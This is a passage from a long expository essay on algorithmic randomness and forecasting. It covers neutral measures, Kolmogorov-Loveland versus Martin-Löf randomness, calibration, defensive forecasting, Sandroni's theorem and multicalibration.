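We could avoid this choice by calling a sequence random if it is random relative to some measure that gives the sequence itself probability zero. Without that condition, every sequence would count as random, because any sequence is random relative to the measure that gives it probability 1. *Measures and their random reals* (2008), by Jan Reimann and Theodore Slaman, proves that a sequence is random in this sense exactly when no program can print it.

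*Probability Measures and Effective Randomness* (2007) sketches both halves of the argument. If a program prints x and the measure gives x probability zero, the probabilities of longer and longer openings of x tend to zero. A test with access to the measure can list these openings, so x fails it. In the harder half, no program prints x. There is then a Martin-Löf random sequence y that contains the same information as x once both are combined with some auxiliary sequence. The translation between x and y turns the fair-coin measure into one for which x is random.

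The theorem makes "random relative to some measure" a very weak property. Consider the sequence whose nth digit is 1 if the nth program stops and 0 if it runs forever. Apart from a fixed set of instructions, its first million digits take only about 20 bits to describe, enough to give the number of 1s among them. The instructions are to run the first million programs until that many have stopped, since the rest never will. Some measure makes this sequence random, even though it is about as far from a record of fair coin tosses as a sequence can be without being computable.

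Another way to avoid the choice is to look for one measure under which every sequence counts as random. A universal test for a measure M gives each sequence a score, with high scores for sequences that look atypical of M. The average score under M is at most 1. M is called neutral if no sequence scores above 1, and Levin proved in 1973 that neutral measures exist.

The existence of a neutral measure is surprising because the test may use M itself as information. *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond* (2026) describes how a more complicated measure also gives the tests more power to find exceptions. The case of two sequences, x and y, shows why a neutral measure can still exist. If the measure puts probability w on x and 1 − w on y, the average score is at most 1, so at least one of the two sequences scores at most 1. When w is 1, that sequence is x, and when w is 0,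 it is y. The values of w at which x scores at most 1 form a closed set, as do those at which y scores at most 1. These sets cover the whole interval from 0 to 1, so they must overlap, and at any value in the overlap both sequences score at most 1. Levin's proof extends this from two sequences to any finite number, and then to all of them at once.

The last step requires a compact space of outcomes, such as the space of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* contain a proof that the whole numbers have no neutral measure. Any probability distribution over them gives very little probability to all sufficiently large numbers, and a test can exploit that.

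No program can compute a neutral measure. If a program could compute M, another program could print a sequence by always choosing a next digit whose probability under M, given the digits so far, is at most 2/3. The probability of the sequence's first n digits would tend to zero as n grows, so the sequence would fail a test. By the easy half of the Reimann-Slaman theorem, a neutral measure must also give a positive probability to every sequence that a program can print, including 0101….

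A neutral measure is useless as a definition of randomness, because it makes every sequence random and no experimental result could count against the hypothesis that the measure is correct. But the *Lecture notes* suggest it as a starting point for Bayesian statistics, and *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond* uses neutral measures with special properties to prove the existence of Gibbs measures, which physicists use to describe systems such as magnets.

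The defender's best reply is to accept that randomness depends on a measure but deny that the choice of measure is a matter of taste. A measure is a hypothesis about where the data came from, and the data can refute it. Computable measures also differ less than they seem to. By a theorem of Levin and Steven Kautz, if a sequence is random relative to a computable measure that gives it probability zero, programs can convert it into a sequence that is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin, and back again. Arithmetic coding, a method of file compression, does something similar with finite records. It turns 1,000 tosses of the 70 per cent coin into about 881 digits that look like fair tosses, and it can turn them back. This is a good reply, but it means giving up the idea that a sequence can be random without reference to anything else.

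### What the tests may know

Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a randomly generated program ever stops, is Martin-Löf random. Suppose we have an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that immediately determines whether any given program will stop. We can then find the binary digits of Ω with one question each. For the first digit, we write a program that runs all programs in parallel and stops once those that have finished have a total probability of more than 1/2. This program stops exactly when Ω is greater than 1/2, so the oracle's answer gives the first digit. We then ask whether Ω is greater than 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first digit, and so on. Someone with this oracle can therefore predict every digit of Ω, just as they can for the sequence 0101….

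A stricter definition requires a sequence to pass every test that a program can carry out with the help of the oracle. Ω fails, but a new version of Ω, the probability that a machine with access to the oracle will stop, passes. These more powerful machines have their own halting problem, and an oracle for that problem would reveal the new number's digits too. The same happens at every level, so the hierarchy has no strictest definition. No sequence is random relative to every possible oracle, because one possible oracle gives the sequence itself. Kamke's argument against unrestricted selection rules is almost the same.

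One reason to define randomness without an oracle is Levin's postulate that physical processes share almost no information with sequences that mathematicians can define but not compute. In Levin's numerical form of the postulate, if it takes R bits to locate one sequence in the physical world and P bits to define another mathematically, the two share less than R + P bits of information. For example, the first could be a library of all mathematical publications and the second a list of all true statements of arithmetic with fewer than 10¹⁰ symbols. Both take few bits to specify, so by the postulate the library contains very little information about the list, however many theorems it contains.

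Levin supports the postulate with a theorem that neither computation nor coin tossing can increase the information one sequence contains about another by more than a constant, except by rare luck. He compares processing a sequence that lacks this information to torturing a witness who knows nothing about the crime. By this argument, if the universe started in a random state and follows computable laws, nothing in it should contain much information about Ω.

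This is a persuasive reason to ignore oracles for the halting problem, but not to ignore ordinary sources of information, which have the same mathematical role. Someone who calls the results of the coin study random has to say whether the tests may use the list of starting sides, and computability doesn't determine the answer.

### Schnorr's objection

Mathematicians have argued more about the choice of tests than about the other three choices. The lists of strings in a Martin-Löf test may never end, and nobody watching one can tell how much probability the remaining strings will add. The corresponding martingales have the same defect, since nobody can tell how far off a program's estimate of the gambler's capital is. *How far is Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness?* (Petrović, 2026) contrasts these with computable martingales, where placing a bet immediately settles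 what the gambler's capital will be after either outcome.

Claus-Peter Schnorr objected around 1970 that this makes Martin-Löf's definition too strict. It can reject a sequence because of winnings that no gambler could calculate. He proposed two weaker definitions. Schnorr randomness counts only tests for which a program can compute the probability of each set U_k to any desired precision. Computable randomness requires only that no computable martingale has unbounded capital. Mathematicians have since added notions between these and Martin-Löf's. Each notion in the table below is strictly stronger than the one above it.

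| Notion | What a random sequence must withstand |
|---|---|
| Schnorr randomness | Martin-Löf tests whose sets have computable probabilities |
| Computable randomness | Computable betting strategies that take the digits in order |
| Partial computable randomness | The same, including strategies that give no answer after some strings |
| Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness | Computable betting strategies that choose the order of the digits |
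| Martin-Löf randomness | All Martin-Löf tests |

All five are defined by computability, so someone who accepts computability as the limit still has to choose among them.

### Betting in any order

Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness once seemed the most promising answer to Schnorr's criticism. An ordinary gambler bets on the digits in order. A Kolmogorov-Loveland gambler can choose any unread digit, read it with or without betting on it first, and use everything read so far to choose the next digit and the stake. The strategy must be computable, so the gambler always knows the current capital. A sequence is Kolmogorov-Loveland random if no such gambler can win without limit by betting on it.

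Andrei Muchnik, Alexei Semenov and Vladimir Uspensky introduced the definition in 1998, proved that every Martin-Löf random sequence meets it, and asked whether the converse was true. In *Kolmogorov-Loveland Randomness and Stochasticity* (2005), Merkle, Miller and colleagues wrote that a proof that the two notions coincide would be a striking argument against Schnorr's criticism. It would show that Martin-Löf's definition is equivalent to one that mentions only gamblers who can calculate everything they do, so the uncomputable martingales would be convenient but not essential.

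Freedom to choose the order helps with the difficulty that Schnorr raised. Suppose the digits at the even places and the digits at the odd places each form a sequence that fails a Martin-Löf test. One strategy reads even places without betting until an opening of the even half appears on the kth list. It then bets that the odd half begins with one of the strings listed by then. There are finitely many of these, and their total probability is at most 2⁻ᵏ, so a correct bet multiplies the stake by at least 2ᵏ. A second strategy does the same with the halves exchanged. For each k, one half appears on its list no later than the other, so at least one of the two bets is correct. At least one strategy therefore makes infinitely many correct bets and, with suitable stakes, wins without limit.

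Merkle and colleagues used this idea to prove that whenever a program splits the positions of a Kolmogorov-Loveland random sequence into two infinite sets, the digits at the positions in at least one set form a Martin-Löf random sequence. Muchnik had already shown that a sequence cannot be Kolmogorov-Loveland random if a program can compute lengths at which its openings are compressible by 1 bit, 2 bits, 3 bits and so on. A sequence that is Kolmogorov-Loveland random but not Martin-Löf random would therefore need compressible openings at lengths no program could compute.

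The definition is awkward, though, because it doesn't always let a gambler combine strategies. Ville's gambler could protect against several possibilities by dividing the capital among strategies, but when strategies choose their own order, two of them may need to read the same digits in different orders. Merkle and colleagues give an example that uses sequences whose 1s mark the numbers on a list that some program produces. There are two strategies such that at least one wins on any given sequence of this kind, but no single strategy wins on all of them.

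### The parity construction

In November, Liu and Meng (2026) proved in *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness* that the two notions differ. They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to help construct the example and develop the proof.

They explain the idea with three digits that contain an even number of 1s, so the only possibilities are 000, 011, 101 and 110, all equally likely. Any two of these digits look like independent fair tosses, but together they determine the third. A test can check the condition after all three digits are visible. A gambler can exploit it only by knowing which three digits belong together while one of them is still unread. The gambler can then read the other two, stake everything on the third and double the capital.

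Liu and Meng impose conditions of this kind on infinitely many separate blocks of digits. A block has to satisfy r independent equations, each of which fixes whether the number of 1s in some set of places is even or odd. Fair coin tosses satisfy all r equations with probability 2⁻ʳ. The digits outside the blocks are fair coin tosses.

The Martin-Löf test that catches these sequences runs every program. Whenever a program of d digits prints a system of at least 2d + m + 1 equations, the test adds all the solutions to its mth list. There are 2ᵈ programs of d digits, so together they contribute a probability of at most

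2ᵈ × 2⁻⁽²ᵈ⁺ᵐ⁺¹⁾ = 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁺ᵐ⁺¹⁾,

and the sum over d = 0, 1, 2, … is 2⁻ᵐ. The test therefore includes every system that has a short enough program, and nobody has to tell it which system governs a particular block.

The gambler would need to be told which digits matter. Liu and Meng choose each system from r²⁴ candidates. Each candidate uses r² places from a pool of r⁸, and no place belongs to more than a fraction 2/r⁶ of the candidates. If r is 1,000, about 240 binary digits are enough to specify one candidate. The test allows programs of nearly 500 digits for a system of that size, which also leaves room for the fixed part of the program if r is large enough. But each place in the pool belongs to at most two in every 10¹⁸ candidates, so without being told, the gambler has hardly any idea which digits matter.

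If a gambler leaves a fixed share of the pool unread, then for most candidates the unread places are enough to keep the equations from determining any of the digits the gambler does read. A gambler who reads the whole pool will eventually reach digits that the equations determine, but can't bet much on every place in case it is one of them. Liu and Meng prove that any winning strategy still wins if the gambler scales down the bets so that the squares of the fractions of capital wagered add up to at most 1/2. On average over the candidates, the fractions wagered on places in the block then add up to at most √2/r², which is about 1.4 millionths for r = 1,000.

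Liu and Meng choose the systems so that, with probability one, the fractions wagered on determined digits have a finite sum over all the blocks. Winning all of those bets would therefore multiply the capital by only a finite factor. The other digits are fair tosses as far as the gambler can tell, and bets of this size on fair tosses don't produce unlimited winnings. Almost every sequence drawn from their measure is therefore Kolmogorov-Loveland random, although all of them fail the test.

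The most promising reply to Schnorr's objection fails, because Martin-Löf's definition rejects some sequences on which no computable gambler can win without limit, even if the gambler can place bets in any order.

The defender can still point out how remote these sequences are. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Base Dependence and Lowness for Kolmogorov-Loveland Randomness*, observes that no computable measure is concentrated on them, since a gambler who bet according to that measure would win. A device that tosses coins and follows a program has no chance of producing one. The two notions are also close in another sense, because Petrović proved that a single computable rule selects a Martin-Löf random sequence from every Kolmogorov-Loveland random one. The rule always moves forward and uses the digits already selected to choose the next place, and different digits never lead to the same place.

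### Base 2 and base 4

A sequence of 0s and 1s can be read as the binary expansion of a number, and that number also has an expansion in base 4. Each base-4 digit stands for two binary digits: 0 for 00, 1 for 01, 2 for 10 and 3 for 11. The quarter's record from the first section begins 10010011, which is 2103 in base 4. Only the notation differs, so one would expect either both expansions to be random or neither.

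Kjos-Hanssen used Liu and Meng's construction to prove that Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness violates this expectation, since some numbers are random by that definition in base 4 but not in base 2. Each base-4 digit corresponds to a pair of binary digits, and the first and second digits of the pairs form the two halves of the binary sequence. The strategies that beat a sequence with two non-random halves have to read the first digits of many pairs before betting on the second digits. A base-4 gambler can't do this, because reading a base-4 digit reveals both of its binary digits at once. Kjos-Hanssen therefore places the parity equations among the first digits in one block and among the second digits in the next, alternating in this way. Both halves of the binary sequence then fail a Martin-Löf test, so some binary gambler wins on it. Base-4 gamblers still fail, for the same reasons as in the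 original construction.

A number that is Kolmogorov-Loveland random in base 2 is always random in base 4 too, because a binary gambler can imitate any base-4 strategy by reading the two digits of each pair one after the other. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified both this result and Liu and Meng's theorem.

Whether a number is Martin-Löf random doesn't depend on the base used to write it. The numbers whose expansions begin with a given string of digits form an interval, and a program can cover an interval from one base with intervals from another whose total length is nearly the same. Any Martin-Löf test in base 4 can therefore be converted into one in base 2, and vice versa. This is an advantage over Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness, since a mathematical property of a number should not depend on how it is written. But computable randomness and Schnorr randomness don't depend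 on the base either, so this advantage doesn't single out Martin-Löf's definition.

Kjos-Hanssen also compares how extra information affects randomness under the two definitions. Every noncomputable oracle makes some Kolmogorov-Loveland random sequence predictable. Under Martin-Löf's definition, some of these oracles leave every random sequence random. Martin-Löf's class of sequences is therefore less sensitive to the exact choice of computability as the limit.

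### Random relative to a measure in physics

In *Irreversibility and randomness*, Nino Dekkers and Klaas Landsman remark that all attempts to define an absolute concept of randomness have failed. They nevertheless use a version of Martin-Löf's definition throughout, and call the sequences that satisfy it "P-random" to make the measure explicit. They study why large collections of particles evolve in one direction, as when a gas spreads to fill its container, although the laws that govern each particle work equally well backwards.

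One of their models is the Kac ring. Black and white balls sit at equal distances around a circle, and some of the links between neighbouring positions are marked. At each step, every ball moves one place clockwise and changes colour if it crosses a marked link. If 90 per cent of the balls start black, 10 per cent of the links are marked, and colours and marks are all independent, the difference between the shares of black and white balls shrinks by a fifth at each step. After ten steps, about 54 per cent of the balls are black.

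In ordinary probability theory, this law holds with probability one for an infinitely long chain of balls, but the theory doesn't identify which arrangements obey it. Dekkers and Landsman, following earlier work by Ken Hiura and Shin-ichi Sasa, prove that every arrangement that is random relative to the i.i.d. measure obeys it. If we take the balls after ten steps and run them backwards, the share of black balls rises from 54 to 90 per cent. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the colours now depend on which links each ball has crossed, so the new starting arrangement is not random relative to an i.i.d. measure.

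Martin-Löf's definition may be stricter than physics requires. It guarantees a whole family of laws about large-scale quantities, but physicists have no use for most of them, and Dekkers and Landsman wonder whether a weaker notion would suit physics better. The definition is also a problem for finite systems, because if there are only finitely many possible arrangements, each with a positive probability, it counts all of them as random. For a real gas, Dekkers and Landsman would use Kolmogorov complexity, which again depends on the choice of machine.

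Most of the physical content of these models is in the probability measure. The i.i.d. measure is one of the sources of irreversibility, while the algorithmic definition identifies individual arrangements that behave as the measure predicts. Dekkers and Landsman consider justifying this measure a major open problem, because collisions between gas particles create correlations and so destroy the independence that the derivation assumes at the start.

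## Forecasts that pass any fixed set of tests

One way to justify a probability measure is to make forecasts with it and compare them with what happens. But a weather forecaster's probabilities can agree with the record of rainy days even if the forecaster knows nothing about the weather. Since the 1990s, mathematicians have found forecasting methods that produce good agreement on any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent picks to make the forecaster fail.

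### Calibration as relative randomness

Let yₙ be 1 if it rains on day n and 0 if it doesn't, and let pₙ be the probability of rain that a forecaster announces beforehand. The forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days with a forecast of 30 per cent, and likewise for every other forecast probability. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, states this condition with selection rules. For each interval of probabilities, such as 0.25 to 0.35, one rule selects the days on which the forecast falls in it. If the rule selects infinitely many days, the average of yₙ − pₙ over the days selected so far must tend to zero.

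We can add rules that use other information available before the outcome, such as "keep the Sundays" or "keep each day that follows a dry day". The outcomes are random relative to the forecasts and the chosen rules if the average of yₙ − pₙ tends to zero in every infinite subsequence that the rules select. When the forecast is always 1/2, this is von Mises's definition of a collective with frequency 1/2. Calibration extends his idea to data whose probabilities change from day to day.

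The probability in a collective never changes, so data can refute the assumption that a sequence is random relative to the chosen rules. A forecaster who knows the rules can avoid refutation much more easily by adjusting the next probability after every outcome.

### Dawid's argument and Oakes's counterexample

In the 1980s the statistician Philip Dawid argued that the computable selection rules determine the right forecasts in the limit. Suppose two programs calculate forecasts pₙ and qₙ from the earlier outcomes, and both are calibrated relative to every computable rule. The rule "keep the days on which pₙ exceeds qₙ by more than 0.01" is computable, apart from details of rounding. If it kept infinitely many days, the frequency of rain on those days would have to match both the average of pₙ and the average of qₙ. That is impossible because the averages differ by more than 0.01, so the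 rule keeps only finitely many days. The same argument works for any other positive gap, and with p and q exchanged, so the difference between pₙ and qₙ tends to zero.

If such a program exists, it gives an objective probability of rain for distant days without any assumption about how the weather works. But the argument shows only that there is at most one right answer in the limit.

David Oakes showed in 1985 that no single program is calibrated on every sequence. Given any program, let the outcome yₙ be 1 when the forecast pₙ is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The average of yₙ − pₙ is then more than 1/2 on the days with forecasts below 1/2, and −1/2 or less on the other days. At least one of these groups of days is infinite, so the program is not calibrated. Traffic forecasts for a road to the beach could fail in a similar way. If the forecast probability of a jam is below 1/2, everybody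 drives and causes one. Otherwise, everybody stays at home and the road is clear.

Oakes's sequence depends on the forecasting program, but *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (V'yugin, 2008) shows that a single sequence can make every computable forecaster fail. It describes a program that uses coin tosses to produce such a sequence with probability close to one. For each forecaster, some computable rule selects days on which the forecasts are biased, and the resulting error, averaged over all days so far, keeps reaching at least 1/16. Some sequences therefore have no right forecasts in Dawid's sense, although such forecasts are unique where they exist.

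### Randomised forecasts

Oakes's construction works only if the outcome can depend on the exact forecast. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can get around it by drawing each forecast at random, as long as the outcome can't depend on the draw. Their forecaster becomes calibrated to any desired accuracy on any sequence, without knowing anything about the sequence beforehand.

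Foster later found a simple version. Suppose the forecaster uses only the values 0, 10, 20, …, 100 per cent. For each value, the forecaster keeps track of the excess, the average of y − p over the days with that forecast. An unused value has an excess of zero. The excess for 0 per cent can't be negative, and the excess for 100 per cent can't be positive. So either some value has an excess of zero, and the forecaster announces it, or the excess changes from positive to negative between two neighbouring values.

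Say the excess is +0.06 for 40 per cent and −0.02 for 50 per cent. The forecaster then announces 40 per cent with probability 1/4 and 50 per cent with probability 3/4. To see why, add up the squared excess over all days so far. A new day with forecast p and excess a changes this total by about 2a(y − p), so the expected change is about

2[¼ × 0.06 × (y − 0.4) − ¾ × 0.02 × (y − 0.5)] = 0.003.

The outcome y has cancelled out. Rain would add to the excess for 40 per cent and reduce the shortfall for 50 per cent, and the forecaster has chosen the odds so that these effects balance. The remainder is proportional to the gap between the two forecasts, so a finer list of values makes it smaller.

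The list of possible forecasts has to become finer over time. V'yugin proves that if the forecasts stay at least Δ apart, an opponent who knows the odds but not the draw can make the average error keep returning to at least Δ/4, either on the days with forecasts above 1/2 or on the others. If the forecasts are multiples of 10 per cent, this is 0.025. However, Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, proves that the forecaster need only choose at random between forecasts that are arbitrarily close together, and so only has to hide the last few decimal places from the opponent.

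Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra extended the result to any countable list of selection rules. The computable rules form such a list, so some randomised forecaster passes all of them on every sequence. But by V'yugin's theorem, no program can carry out this forecaster's method.

Calibration from ignorance is also slow. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) reports that the best known method's total calibration error over T days grows slightly more slowly than T^(2/3), and that no method can guarantee growth slower than T^0.543. By comparison, the number of heads in T tosses of a fair coin typically differs from T/2 by an amount proportional to T^0.5.

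### Defensive forecasting

A forecaster doesn't need to randomise if the tests are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast makes only a tiny difference to them. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe the tests as bets. Each day, before the forecast, a bettor announces a continuous function f. If the forecast is p, the bettor buys f(p) tickets at a price of p each, and every ticket pays 1 if it rains. A negative number means selling tickets. The bettor's gain is

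f(p)(y − p).

The forecaster looks at f and chooses p as follows:

- If f(p) = 0 for some p, forecast that p. The gain is 0.
- If f is positive everywhere, forecast 1. The gain is f(1)(y − 1), which is zero or negative.
- If f is negative everywhere, forecast 0. The gain is f(0)y, which is also zero or negative.

There are no other cases, because a continuous function that is positive at one point and negative at another must be zero somewhere between them. The bettor therefore makes no profit on any day, whatever the weather does.

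The simplest bettor tests whether the forecasts add up to the right number of rainy days. Let S be the sum of y − p over all past days, and let the bettor always buy S tickets. After another day, the square of the total error is

S² + 2S(y − p) + (y − p)².

The middle term is twice the bettor's gain, so it is never positive, and the last term is at most 1. After T days the square is at most T, so the average error is at most 1/√T.

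To test calibration, the bettor gives more weight to past days with forecasts close to p. Suppose the weight is one minus the difference between the two forecasts, and f(p) is the weighted sum of the past errors. A record might begin like this:

| Day | f(p) | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | rain | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5(1 − \|p − 0.5\|) | 1 | dry | −1 |
| 3 | 0.5(1 − \|p − 0.5\|) − p | 0.5 | rain | +0.5 |
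| 4 | 1 − \|p − 0.5\| − p | 0.75 | | |

Calculating these forecasts requires no theory of the weather. On the first day, any forecast will do. On the second, f is positive everywhere, so the forecast is 1. On the third and fourth days, the forecast is the value at which f is zero.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows how to choose the weights so that the forecasts are calibrated in a slightly relaxed sense, which replaces sharp intervals of forecasts with weightings that change gradually. For every such weighting, the total error after T days is less than 2√T, which over 10,000 days averages less than 0.02 a day.

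This doesn't contradict Oakes. On his sequence the forecasts approach 1/2, and each day's outcome depends on whether that day's forecast is just below 1/2. A rule with a sharp cutoff at 1/2 could separate the two kinds of day, but a bet that varies continuously with the forecast can't. Vovk and colleagues point out that an observer who reads the forecasts to a fixed number of decimal places can't detect the failure either.

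They also tried their method on 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, followed by 1,000 0s and then 1,000 1s. During the tosses, its forecasts were almost the same as the share of 1s so far. The forecasts fell fairly quickly after the 0s began, then rose again when the 1s began but lingered around 0.5.

Other laws of probability can take the place of calibration. Ville showed that for every such law there is a betting strategy that makes the bettor rich if the law fails. If the strategy is continuous, a forecaster who plays against it produces forecasts that obey the law on any data. Vovk and colleagues conjecture that every natural result of classical probability theory has a continuous strategy. *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces the idea back to Levin's neutral measure, under which every sequence counts as random. No program can compute that measure. But a defensive forecaster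 faces only one chosen betting strategy at a time, and the forecasts are computable if the strategy is.

### What resolution adds

A forecaster can pass a test without predicting individual days well. Perdomo and Recht show that a forecaster can get the total number of rainy days right to within one day by forecasting 0 on the first day and then repeating the previous day's outcome. But if rain and dry weather alternate, beginning with rain, every forecast is wrong.

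They give a similar example for prediction ranges. An estate agent who wants price ranges that are right 90 per cent of the time can, without looking at any houses, give nine out of ten a range that includes every possible price and the tenth a range that includes none.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, separate calibration from the ability to tell days apart, which forecasters call resolution. They start from the Brier score, the average of (y − p)², for which lower is better. It is the sum of two parts. The calibration score is the average squared difference between each forecast and the frequency of rain on days with that forecast. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast, so a low refinement score means high resolution. For alternating weather, four forecasters would get these scores in the long run:

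| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 75% | 25% | 1/16 | 0 | 1/16 |
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third forecaster is more useful than the second, even though the second is calibrated and the third is not. Even the fourth, who repeats yesterday's weather, sorts the days perfectly and errs only in labelling them.

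Wrong labels are easy to correct. Foster and Hart prove that if we replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on previous days that had the same forecast, the Brier score falls in the long run by at least the calibration score, whatever the weather. In the table, this makes the third and fourth forecasters' forecasts match the first's after two days. It doesn't help the second forecaster, who gives every day the same forecast.

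Keeping track of past forecasts and outcomes cannot guarantee a low refinement score. If a fair coin determines the weather, nobody can expect a Brier score below 1/4. A score well below that over a long period is evidence that the forecaster has used a pattern in the weather. Foster and Hart therefore recommend judging experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

Judging forecasters by calibration alone can encourage them to hide what they know. Suppose a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance of rain for each of ten days, it rained on four of them, and the forecaster is now certain of rain tomorrow. An honest forecast of 100 per cent leaves the record for 50 per cent forecasts unchanged, but another forecast of 50 per cent improves it to five days out of eleven. Qiao and Zhao prove that no reasonable measure of calibration can both remove such incentives and limit the losses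 of everyone who acts on the forecasts. They largely overcome this conflict by assuming that small random disturbances affect the true probabilities.

Another way to demand resolution is to add selection rules. If the weather alternates daily, the forecaster who always says 50 per cent fails a test that counts only the odd-numbered days. Vovk proves that a forecaster can also be sure of passing such tests, provided they depend continuously on the forecast and on the information available that day. If the forecaster knows whether the date is odd or even, alternating weather forces the forecasts towards 100 per cent and 0 per cent. If the weather follows a fair coin, the same method gives forecasts close to 50 per cent. The forecaster passes in both cases, so the two kinds of weather can be distinguished by the forecasts but not by the test results.

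### Sandroni's theorem and its limits

In 2003 Sandroni proved that ignorant forecasters can pass far more than calibration tests. Suppose a test passes or fails a forecaster based on n forecasts and outcomes, and anyone who announces the true probabilities passes with probability at least 0.95, whatever those probabilities are. Then there is a way of choosing forecasts at random that passes with probability at least 0.95 on every sequence of n outcomes.

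The proof treats the test as a game. The forecaster chooses a plan, which gives a forecast for every possible run of earlier outcomes, and an opponent chooses the outcomes. If the opponent draws the outcomes at random with known odds, the forecaster can announce the true probabilities and pass with probability at least 0.95. Because this holds for any odds, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the forecaster also has a single random strategy that passes with at least that probability whatever outcomes the opponent chooses. The theorem requires a finite number of options on both sides. The opponent has 2ⁿ sequences. There are infinitely many plans, but two plans that pass on the same sequences count as one, which leaves finitely many.

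The argument fails if the test has no deadline. Suppose a theorist must announce a whole measure P before the first outcome. We can extend any string until it is as improbable as we like under P by repeatedly adding the less probable digit, which at least halves the probability each time. We extend every finite string this way, far enough that the probabilities of the extended strings add up to at most 0.05, and reject P if the outcomes ever begin with one of them. The true measure then survives with probability at least 0.95. But if an ignorant theorist picks a measure at random from a list P₁, P₂, P₃, …, an opponent who knows the list can make the theorist fail for certain by starting with a string that leads to the rejection of P₁, extending it to one that leads to the rejection of P₂, and so on. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni later constructed a test that no method of choosing measures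 at random can count on passing. However, nobody knows how long the rejection will take.

Computing time is another limit. Solving Sandroni's game directly for 100 outcomes means considering 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, and Lance Fortnow and Vohra showed that for some tests there is probably no practical shortcut. In a test based on factoring, the first outcomes give a large number N in binary, and the rest give a second number. The forecaster fails only if N is the product of two different primes, the second number is the smaller of them, and the forecasts gave its digits a combined probability of less than 1 in 1,000. Somebody who announces the true probabilities rarely fails, because only one continuation of each N can cause a failure. An ignorant forecaster who reliably passed could find the smaller prime by drawing digits at random with the forecast probabilities a few thousand times. As far as anyone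 knows, ordinary computers can't factor very large numbers in a reasonable time.

### Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

Forecasts can be calibrated overall and badly wrong for particular groups. Suppose a hospital gives 500 men and 500 women a 20 per cent risk of some illness, and 150 of the men and 50 of the women fall ill. The total of 200 matches the forecasts, but the rate was 30 per cent for the men and 10 per cent for the women. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a chosen class. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) describes the class in the original work as all groups whose membership a small circuit can compute from a person's data.

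We can reach multicalibration on a given set of records by repeated correction. We look for a group in which the people given a particular forecast have an average outcome that differs from it, change their forecasts to that average, and repeat. If these people make up a share w of the population and their forecasts were wrong by α on average, the correction lowers the Brier score by wα². For the men in the example, the reduction is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. If we correct only errors of at least 0.1 that affect at least 5 per cent of the population, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.0005. The score starts at 1 or less and can't go below zero, so we need at most 2,000 corrections, however many groups are in the class.

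In 2021, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a broader requirement called outcome indistinguishability, which applies the idea behind pseudorandom generators to forecasts. A distinguisher is a function f(x, p, y) of a person's data, forecast and outcome. The forecasts pass if, for every distinguisher in a chosen class, the average of f hardly changes when we replace the real outcomes with tosses of coins whose biases are the forecasts. In the hospital example, let f be 1 for a man with a forecast of 20 per cent who falls ill, and 0 for everybody else. Its average over the 1,000 patients is 0.15 with the real outcomes but about 0.10 with the coin tosses, so the hospital's forecasts fail.

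Perdomo and Recht show that this is again a condition on weighted errors. Since y is either 0 or 1, replacing the outcomes changes the average of f by the average of

[f(x, p, 1) − f(x, p, 0)] × (y − p).

The expression in square brackets works like a selection rule, except that it can give weights other than 0 and 1. Defensive forecasting can therefore guarantee outcome indistinguishability for many classes of distinguishers, on any sequence of outcomes.

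Larger classes of tests need more data. In Perdomo and Recht's bound for i.i.d. data, the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. Suppose a hospital records ten yes-or-no attributes. If each attribute may be required, excluded or ignored, there are 59,049 groups to test. Allowing every union of these groups raises the number to 2¹⁰²⁴, and at 95 per cent confidence the bound then requires about 49 times as many patients for the same accuracy. Finding a group with a large error can also take an impractical amount of computing, as it can in fairness auditing.

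If the class contains every sufficiently large group, nobody can confirm from finite data that ordinary forecasts pass. Zhao and colleagues prove this for forecasts of numerical quantities, such as the cost of a hospital stay. If no two patients have identical records, data that agree with the forecasts could also have come from a world in which each patient's record determines the cost exactly. In that world, the patients whose stays cost more than the forecast median form a large group for which the forecasts are badly wrong. This is another form of Kamke's difficulty, because the outcomes define the group.

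### Evidence and guarantees

Perdomo and Recht write that calibration "doesn't mean much", apart from giving people a shared way to interpret forecasts. They are right about forecasters who know the tests and can adjust after every outcome, because those forecasters were certain to pass. It doesn't follow that relative randomness is almost uninformative about the world.

The conclusion doesn't extend to a measure fixed without regard to the test. One such measure is the hypothesis that a coin is fair and its tosses are independent. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, 1,000 tosses will produce about 600 heads, more than six standard deviations above the 500 that the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis would almost certainly fail, so passing is good evidence against a bias of that size. Ignorant forecasters pass because they can change their probabilities, which a physicist who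 assumes that atoms decay independently at a constant rate can't do.

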